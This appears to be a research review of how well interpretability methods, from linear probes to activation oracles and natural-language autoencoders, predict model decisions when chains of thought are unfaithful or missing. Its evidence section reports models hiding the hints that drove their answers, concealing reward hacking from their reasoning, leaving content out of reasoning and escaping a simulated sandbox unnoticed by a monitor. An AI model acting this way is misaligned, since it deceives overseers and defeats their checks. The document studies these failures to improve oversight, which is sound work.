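# How well interpretability methods predict model decisions when the model's stated reasons are missing or unfaithful

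## Why a model's stated reasons may not predict its decisions, and how prediction is used as a test

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time. It usually gives reasons with its answers, and many recent models first write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that ends in the answer. Researchers have found many cases in which these reasons give a wrong account of how the model reached its answer. They have also developed other ways of explaining a model, some of which examine the numbers inside it while others only vary the question. The practical issue is whether any of these methods lets an observer predict what the model will do when its stated reasons are missing or unfaithful.

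*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced which internal components were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly answered "36 + 59". The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside components that did calculate. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer would not reveal the difference. The difference would matter for predicting the model's errors, because someone who believed the description would look for missed carries.

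### Faithful, unfaithful and absent rationales

A stated rationale is the reasons a model gives in words for a decision, before or after it answers. A "decision" is any output someone might want to predict, such as a choice between options, a refusal, or a shortcut in a coding task.

Barez and colleagues call a rationale faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. They break this into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, which rules out cases where the model settled the answer on other grounds and argued for it afterwards. The reasoning must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause, though not every internal computation. It should also be sound, meaning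 that it follows the norms of correct reasoning, but they soften this condition because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

An unfaithful rationale misstates what drove the decision. A rationale is absent when the model gives no usable reasons, as when it returns only "declined". An observer at least knows that something is missing when the rationale is absent, whereas a fluent but unfaithful rationale can make the observer confident and wrong.

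Methods for explaining a model also differ in the access they need. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, for example by changing a question and observing how the answer changes. Reading a stated rationale is a black-box method because the rationale is itself an output. A white-box method uses the model's internal numbers, such as its weights or its activations (the values it computes at each layer and each position in the text).

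Many published papers assume that a model's stated reasons are accurate. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain of thought. They estimated that 21.7% made a central claim that depends on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

### Evidence that the problem is real

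The most direct way to detect a false rationale is to introduce a known cause for the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or a line of fake metadata containing the answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model had used the hint, and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In one case Claude answered D to the plain question and C when the metadata pointed to C, but its chain of thought didn't mention the metadata.

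The unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain why they left out the hint. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time in most of the test scenarios. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. In one example from the company, a hint points to "fish" as the food that raises cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument for that answer.

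These results come from early 2025 models in a contrived setting. Anthropic also pointed out that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid revealing its actual reasoning. So the 25% figure shows that the failure can be common, but it is not an estimate for current systems.

This failure also occurs without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary comparison questions in both orders. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered No. That reasoning implies Yes to the reversed question, but the model argued that "south of" means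 little for places on different continents and answered No again. Over 200 tries at each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. A reader who relied on the first rationale to predict the second answer would therefore have been wrong more than half the time.

The full test had 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured one answer, Yes or No, across that whole group of questions, and the version it got wrong was the one where the other answer was correct. The rate of unfaithful pairs varied widely by model.

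| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The lowest figures belong to models that reason at length before answering, which is encouraging, although the strict criteria catch only one kind of unfaithfulness. Another possible explanation is that changing a question's wording may change which facts the model recalls, and different facts could lead to a different answer without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation fits better, partly because trained classifiers could to some extent predict the model's lean towards Yes or No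 from its activations before the reasoning began. They call that evidence preliminary. They also describe their measure as behavioural, because consistent answers to a pair of questions are necessary but not sufficient for the stated reasoning to be faithful to the model's inner computation.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone tracking hacking by the words in the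 reasoning would have concluded that it was declining when it was increasing. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of a production model, and the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end.

Missing rationales are also a growing concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving systems are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers anticipated. According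 to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is clear, and a model can now solve a fairly hard problem without producing any reasoning for an observer to read.

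The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute has no data on how often models leave content out without being told to. In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with safeguards switched off.

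### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A transformer (the kind of network behind these models) spreads its computation over many numbers, so a few sentences can't describe all of it. They first reproduced the usual result on three small open models, in which at least 80% of hint-driven answers came with a chain of thought that omitted the hint. Then they put the same chains through other tests. One replaces the entire chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, which would mean that the answer depended on the text. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that the hint test had labeled unfaithful passed, and in one setting 60% did.

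Passing that test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a chain of thought can help produce an answer and still misdescribe the reason for it. If a hint leads the model to invent an argument for the hinted option, deleting that argument might well change the answer, even though the hint was the real reason for it.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether hints go unmentioned only because a short account has to be selective. If so, drawing more samples should eventually produce a chain that mentions the hint, so they measured the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-driven samples does. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, this chance was close to 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With hints hidden in metadata or in black squares marking an option, extra samples made little difference for any model. By their reasoning, then, incompleteness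 accounts for some of the omissions with the professor's hint but few with the other two. Most observers read only one rationale, so the figure of 0.9 overstates their chance of seeing the hint mentioned. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its samples, independently each time, would come close to that figure, because $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$.

The disagreement is partly about how to define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues include completeness in the definition, so they count a rationale that omits a decisive hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava keep the two separate, and they fairly point out that omitting the hint doesn't prove the rest of the rationale false. Under either definition, the omission is a problem for anyone trying to predict the model's decisions. A rationale that omits the hint may predict them well while the hint is present, but it will fail when the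 hint is removed.

### Prediction as the test

In the hint experiments, the researchers knew what had caused the model's decision because they had inserted the hint themselves. The true cause of an ordinary decision is unknown, so an observer can't check the model's explanation against it. The observer can instead use the explanation to predict what the model will do on another input, run the model on that input, and compare the results. This test scores a sentence from the model, a list of important words and a diagram of internal components on the same scale.

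*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they let an observer infer the model's outputs on changed inputs. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" because "all birds can fly", the observer should expect it to say yes for penguins as well. In one real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Moroccans mostly avoid pork, but then answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. Its explanation was coherent and factually correct, but would lead an observer to predict the wrong answer. Across the paper's data, there was no correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how precisely it predicted the model's outputs, so judging an explanation's plausibility cannot replace testing its predictions.

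Their main score, precision, is the share of correct inferences among the changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. To check that precision separates good explanations from bad ones, they forced the model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But an observer might have guessed many of those outputs without any explanation, and precision doesn't account for this.

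Uplift closes the gap by subtracting what the observer could do anyway:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Suppose a model approves or declines loans, and observers have to predict its decisions on 200 new applications. One group sees the applications and some past decisions, and gets 124 right (62%). Another group also sees an explanation of the model, and gets 146 right (73%). The uplift is the difference, 11 percentage points. If the model instead declined 90% of applicants, observers could score 90% by always guessing "declined", so an explanation that brought them to 91% would add only one point. Uplift can also be negative, as it would be for someone who relied on the BLT explanation. Estimates of uplift from small samples are imprecise. With 50 applications per group, the standard error on the 11-point difference would be about 9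 points.

The comparison is fair only if both groups have the same information apart from the explanation. If the group with an internal tool can also ask the model extra questions, its predictions may be better because of the questions rather than the tool.

A good prediction score is only limited evidence of what causes a model's decisions. An observer told that the loan model favours high incomes may predict well even if the model actually uses postcodes, as long as rich applicants live in the same few places. Only applications where high incomes and those postcodes don't occur together would reveal the mistake. The score also depends on who reads the explanation. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights are useless to a person, even though they are a perfectly faithful explanation of the model.

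### Four prediction tasks

"Predicting a model's decision" can mean several things, and a method may do well at one of them and badly at another.

The narrowest kind of prediction identifies the model's answer to a given input before the model has written it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) does this without internal access, by cutting off the chain of thought after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If later sentences no longer change the answer, the model had probably settled on it already. White-box methods try to predict the answer from the model's activations. Neither approach explains why the model gives that answer. For example, a signal that Gemini is about to answer No to a question about the Ajay River doesn't show whether the answer comes from geography or from a habit of saying No.

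Predicting decisions on new inputs requires more, because the explanation has to give the observer enough of a rule to cover cases the model has not yet seen. The loan example and the penguin question both involve this kind of prediction.

One test is to predict whether a small edit to the input would change the decision, such as whether Claude would have gone back to D if someone had deleted the metadata line. The observer must know which parts of the input the answer depends on, and a correct general rule may not be enough to determine that for a particular case. A list of influential phrases might be enough, even if it doesn't help predict the decision on the next applicant.

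In omission detection, an observer who already knows the model's decision judges whether its stated reasons leave out a factor that mattered. A detector can succeed without identifying that factor, in which case readers learn not to trust the rationale but get no better explanation. Its accuracy should also be compared with a simple baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't mention the hint in about 75% of its hint-driven answers, so a detector that flagged every one of them would have been right about 75% of the time without examining any.

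## The methods under test and what each one reads

Methods for explaining a model differ in what they give an observer to predict from. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow hidden decision rules, then gave a predictor ten of a model's decisions together with the output of one method. One model's hidden rule is to buy any used car. It decided to buy a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, eight seats, a cloth interior and a price of $37,259. Ideally, a method's output for this car would point to the word "used".

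### Black-box methods

The simplest material a method can read is a list of questions with the model's answers. For the car model, each line gives ten facts about a car, followed by yes or no. The list accurately records what the model did, but it may lack cases needed to identify the model's rule. Suppose the rule combines three conditions, each true of about half the cars. These conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and ten random cars will miss about two on average, because $8 \times (7/8)^{10} \approx 2.1$. The used cars in a small sample may also happen to be the cheap ones, so a rule about price would fit the answers as well as a rule about whether the car is used.

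An observer can also ask the model why it made a decision. The reply is a stated rationale, with all the weaknesses that the hint experiments exposed. The model also has the whole conversation in context when it replies, so it may draw a conclusion that it had not drawn when it made the decision, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

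Prefilling is a way to get a reason from a model that doesn't normally give one. The observer writes the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Zhong and colleagues entered the model's actual answer followed by "because", as in "yes, because", and took the next ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody had trained the car model to explain itself, and its continuation was empty. Models that had learned to explain their rule accurately gave the right facts and thresholds. Models that had learned to cite facts that played no part in their rule also cited those facts when prefilled. Prefilling can therefore produce a reason that a model would otherwise leave out, but it doesn't ensure that the reason is true.

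### Linear probes and the need for labels

White-box methods start from activations. The activation at one token is a vector of numbers, written $h$, or $h_\ell$ when the layer $\ell$ matters. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, this vector has 768 numbers.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a single property from $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

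To train a probe, a researcher collects activations from cases with known labels, for example 1 if the model went on to answer yes and 0 if it answered no. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to the labels. The predictor then receives $p$ for each new case. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, for instance, the probe gives an 88% probability of yes.

Researchers can label a model's answers by running the model and recording what it does, but hidden reasons are much harder to label. To train a probe to detect rationales that leave out the real cause, researchers need examples where they know that cause. This usually means planting it, as Anthropic did with its hints. Researchers can label only the factors they have thought of, and a probe trained on planted influences might fail on ones that don't resemble them.

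The other white-box tools need no labels for the property the observer is looking for, so they can reveal a factor that nobody suspected. However, their output is harder to check. A researcher can measure a probe's accuracy on labelled cases held back from training, but needs another experiment to confirm a surprising description from a label-free tool.

Even with good labels, a linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, because the probe only computes a weighted sum, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note. It can also pick up a property in the activation that the model doesn't use for its decision.

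### The logit lens

At its last layer, a model multiplies $h$ by a large output matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine which token is likely to come next. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to a middle layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally performs before using the output matrix. The method needs no training at all.

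In the car example, the predictor received the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each of the model's 26 layers. At the first layer, they were mostly punctuation. "Yes" had the highest score about halfway through and again in the last two layers. The logit lens can therefore reveal an answer well before the model has finished computing it. But for the layers that Zhong and colleagues print as an example, none of the listed tokens are about the car's condition.

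That is because the method turns every activation into scores for single tokens, so a rule such as "buy if used" can show up only if one of its words scores highly. Early layers may also hold information in a form that doesn't suit the output matrix, which would explain the punctuation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short list of active features. In its common form, an encoder computes the features $f$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

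$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in $h$, and the training keeps most of them at zero by minimising

$$\| h - \hat{h} \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. At this point a feature is only a number, so a person or a language model looks at the texts in which it is most active and writes a short description of it. The predictor receives these descriptions and the strength of each feature.

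For the BMW, one version of the method listed about 137 features, even after Zhong and colleagues removed about 380 whose descriptions didn't match car-related keywords. At one layer, "describing condition" had a strength of 5.99, "certain model year" 5.90 and "car brands and models" 5.81. Only the condition affects this model's decision, but the predictor can't infer this from three nearly equal strengths.

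An SAE can list only the features it has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn of unpredictable gaps, and a concept rare in the SAE's training text may have no feature of its own. The feature descriptions are also guesses based on examples, and some features have no description.

Even an accurately described feature may matter little to the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some SAE features responded very strongly to particular names, but the model still got 98% of the test prompts right with fifteen of them switched off at once. Those fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so the model could probably get the name from elsewhere. This is one task on a tiny model, but it shows that a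 feature can look like an obvious explanation without being necessary.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is an attempt to show how features act on each other. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a component from its input, again by way of a few active features. For a given prompt, researchers draw a graph that runs from the input tokens through the features to the answer. The weight on the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is roughly

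$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is and $z_t$ is the total input to the target feature. A positive weight means that $s$ promoted $t$, and a negative weight means that $s$ suppressed it. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 came from a graph of this kind.

The predictor gets the graph as text, with a description, position and strength for each feature and a weight for each edge. Zhong and colleagues kept only the features related to the facts in the question, but the text was still so long that they had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and the cut may have removed something useful.

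The calculation treats the model's attention pattern (which earlier tokens it draws on at each point) as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The transcoders only approximate the components they replace, and the descriptions of their features are guesses, as they are for an SAE.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by further training a copy of the model under study. The prompt names the layer, leaves a placeholder for each activation and ends with a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

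$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ but discards its length, so the oracle doesn't receive anything the model encodes in the length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to take. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it produces up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The training therefore uses known answers, but an observer can ask about properties that none of the examples covered. Whether the oracle answers those questions correctly depends on how well it generalises.

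Because activation oracles practise reproducing nearby text, they sometimes answer a question by working out the surrounding text and using that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested publicly released oracles and found that many apparent successes came from doing this, which they call text inversion. An observer who already has the text learns nothing new from such an answer. Many other answers were too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

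An oracle's confidence would be useful if it separated correct answers from invented ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, using models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Four oracles had to identify the word from the models' activations, choosing from 20 possible words. When the researchers asked an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the number was nearly always high. For a model whose secret word was "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one.

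Repeating the question worked much better. The researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence. This was 75% for the correct answer about "blue" and 10% for the wrong one. They compared confidence measures by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Oracle | Correct when writing freely | Correct when scoring the 20 words | AUROC of the stated number | AUROC of agreement over 20 samples |
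|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 |

Agreement is good for ranking answers, but it only roughly matches the probability that an answer is correct. Its average gap from actual accuracy ranged from about 6 to 18 percentage points across the four oracles.

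The oracles were also more accurate when they scored each of the 20 words than when they wrote freely. Most of their wrong free answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" and "password". An observer can score a list of options to predict a loan decision, because the options are known. Scoring a list is less useful for finding the reason behind the decision, since there is seldom a complete list of possible reasons.

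In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think that the original training questions encouraged vagueness and guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answers. To replace them, they had another language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text that the target model had written itself, used five neighbouring layers instead of one, and added the activations more strongly. On their own benchmark, where 0 means guessing, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

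They describe the gain in capability as marginal and the gain in usability as substantial. Hallucinations became more common at first, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Over the remaining changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations improved from 68.8% to 84.6%. Filtering by agreement between samples can raise reliability further, but it leaves fewer cases with an answer. On a secret-word task, keeping only answers that at least 8 of 10 samples agreed on raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in just 19.4% of cases.

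Bauer and colleagues also found that some oracles answered "No" to yes-or-no questions almost regardless of the content. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which looks like guessing, but the difference between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. A study that gives the predictor only the oracle's written answer would therefore lose most of the information the oracle had extracted. However, the oracles they trained further on narrow tasks never outperformed simple linear probes.

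Newer oracles read more of the model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe by Choi and colleagues in which the oracle receives activations from every layer. A fifth of the oracle's training consists of predicting the model's responses when the model doesn't write out its reasoning first. This is close to predicting a decision with no rationale.

### Natural-language autoencoders

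A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor has to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Over many activations, the training minimises the average of

$$\| h - \text{AR}(z) \|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that grows as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original:

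$$r(h, z) = - \| h - \text{AR}(z) \|^2$$

The finished NLAs reached a "fraction of variance explained" of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score from always guessing the average activation.

This reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable largely because, before the reinforcement learning, the researchers train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

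The descriptions contain many false statements about the passage the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports accuracy figures for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, those about a named person or thing 28%, and those about a specific detail 24%. Many of the errors are near misses. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

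Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were true more often. The evidence for this advice comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check. The advice may not apply to claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are usually what an observer wants to know.

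The Alignment Forum post also describes an experiment on whether good reconstruction depends on true descriptions. The researchers trained NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and started one on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Reinforcement learning reduced the normally trained NLA's share of correct claims from 21% to 7.6%.

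One possible reason is that the descriptions usually quote the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that word, still explained 0.67 of the variance. The researchers' NLAs were small and had little training data. Anthropic's was much more accurate but had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to which descriptions to believe.

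An NLA reads a single activation at a single layer, so it can't show how the model arrived at that activation. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. Some information in a model may also be impossible to put into words. An NLA generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

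### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

Gradient attribution scores each part of an input by how strongly a small change to it would affect the output. For a yes-or-no decision, let $\Delta$ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and let $e_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ at the model's input. The score of the token is

$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\|$$

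Zhong and colleagues add up these scores over the tokens that make up each fact about the car. The method needs no training, but it only measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in the input. Suppose a model buys any car under $40,000. For a car at $15,000, a slightly different price wouldn't change the decision, so the price might get a low score even though the model decides on price alone.

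Relevance patching (RelP) is a refinement that grew out of a more direct test, activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and see how much the output changes. This measures a real effect, but it takes a separate run for every component. A cheaper estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient:

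$$\hat{c} = (n(x') - n(x))^\top g$$

Here $n(x)$ and $n(x')$ are the component's activations on the two inputs, and $g$ is the gradient of the output score with respect to that component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces $g$ with a coefficient computed by passing the output score backwards through the layers under rules that reduce noise and keep the total constant. In one case, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large (the results of one type of processing block), the plain gradient estimate had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects of patching, while RelP's estimate had a correlation of 0.956.

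For the BMW, RelP gave the car's condition a score of 7.85, the price 6.82, the year 4.80 and the colour 0.91. The condition correctly ranks first, but the price is close behind, even though the rule doesn't use it. The scores suggest that the condition matters, but they don't show which condition leads to a yes, so the predictor has to work out from the ten decisions that "used" does.

### What "non-gradient" means

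Zhong and colleagues contrast gradient attribution and RelP with "non-gradient" white-box methods. The label is loose, because some of the non-gradient methods also rely on gradients. Two of the paper's SAE variants use gradients to choose which features to show the predictor, and the edge weights in circuit tracing are themselves attributions. The table covers only what a method does when it explains a decision, so it doesn't count the gradient descent that researchers normally use to train probes, SAEs, transcoders, activation oracles and NLAs.

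| Method | Needs labels for the property sought? | Uses gradients to explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer list, direct question, prefilling | No | No |
| Linear probe | Yes | No |
| Logit lens | No | No |
| SAE, features ranked by strength | No | No |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | No | Yes |
| Circuit tracing | No | Yes |
| Activation oracle | No, but it trains on answers to other questions | No |
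| NLA | No | No |
| Gradient attribution | No | Yes |
| RelP | No | Yes, in modified form |

The "non-gradient" label mostly captures a difference in what the predictor receives. Gradient attribution and RelP score each input fact by its influence on the decision, whereas a probe, a logit lens or an NLA gives a reading of what an activation contains. A poor result for the non-gradient group therefore doesn't show that those methods failed for lack of gradients. The SAE variant that ranks features by gradient still gave the predictor no reliable help with the planted rules, and activation patching measures effects on the output without gradients, by running the model again.

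## Planted decision rules: which methods improve prediction

The used-car model is one of 720 model organisms that Zhong and colleagues trained to follow decision rules they chose. A model organism is a model that researchers give a known behaviour so they can test methods on it. Because Zhong and colleagues knew every rule, they could measure whether a tool improves an observer's predictions and whether it identifies the facts that matter to the decision.

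### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting an internal tool with information that prompting alone would have revealed. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to work out why a model declines loans, and then predicts the model's next decisions well. If the model would have stated its rule accurately when asked, the SAE added no new information.

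The choice of baseline also affected which method looked best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where researchers tried to extract knowledge that models had learned to conceal. White-box tools consistently did better than a baseline that used only a record of the models' inputs and outputs, but worse than black-box prompting.

To avoid this problem, Zhong and colleagues used training to control what each model says about its own decisions. They also gave every method the same examples.

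### The most a tool can add

They derived a mathematical limit on the gain from a tool. Let $D$ be the decisions the observer has already seen, $V$ any explanation the model has given, $X$ a new input, and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no decision on it. The best accuracy that any observer could achieve is

$$\text{Acc}^*(D,V) = \sup_f \, \Pr[f(D,V,X) = Y]$$

where $f$ ranges over every possible way of turning this information into a prediction. If the observer also has a tool's output $W$, the improvement satisfies

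$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats. A yes-or-no decision with equally likely answers has $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of uncertainty.

The lower limit is zero because an ideal observer can ignore an unhelpful tool. For the upper limit, let $p$ be the probability of a yes before the observer sees $W$, and $q$ the probability afterwards. An ideal observer picks the likelier answer, which is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The average gain is therefore

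$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|q - \tfrac{1}{2}| - |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|\,\right] \le \mathbb{E}\,|q - p|$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $W$ changed the observer's probabilities. The average of this divergence is exactly $I$. Since the average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average, the bound follows.

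In the experiment, RelP improved prediction accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when the models gave no explanation. An ideal observer would need at least $2 \times 0.047^2 \approx 0.0044$ nats of information to improve that much. This is less than 1% of the uncertainty in a balanced decision, so very little information could be enough in principle.

But more information doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. Suppose an observer is 90% sure of a yes, and a tool changes that to either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. The tool supplies about 0.075 nats of information, so the bound allows a gain of up to 19 points. The observer still predicts yes every time, so accuracy stays at 90%.

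The bound also applies only to ideal observers, whereas the predictors in Pando are language models. A language model may fail to use information in a tool's output, so the output may contain useful information even if predictions don't improve. Predictions may also improve with a tool that adds no information, if its output helps the model find a pattern in the examples.

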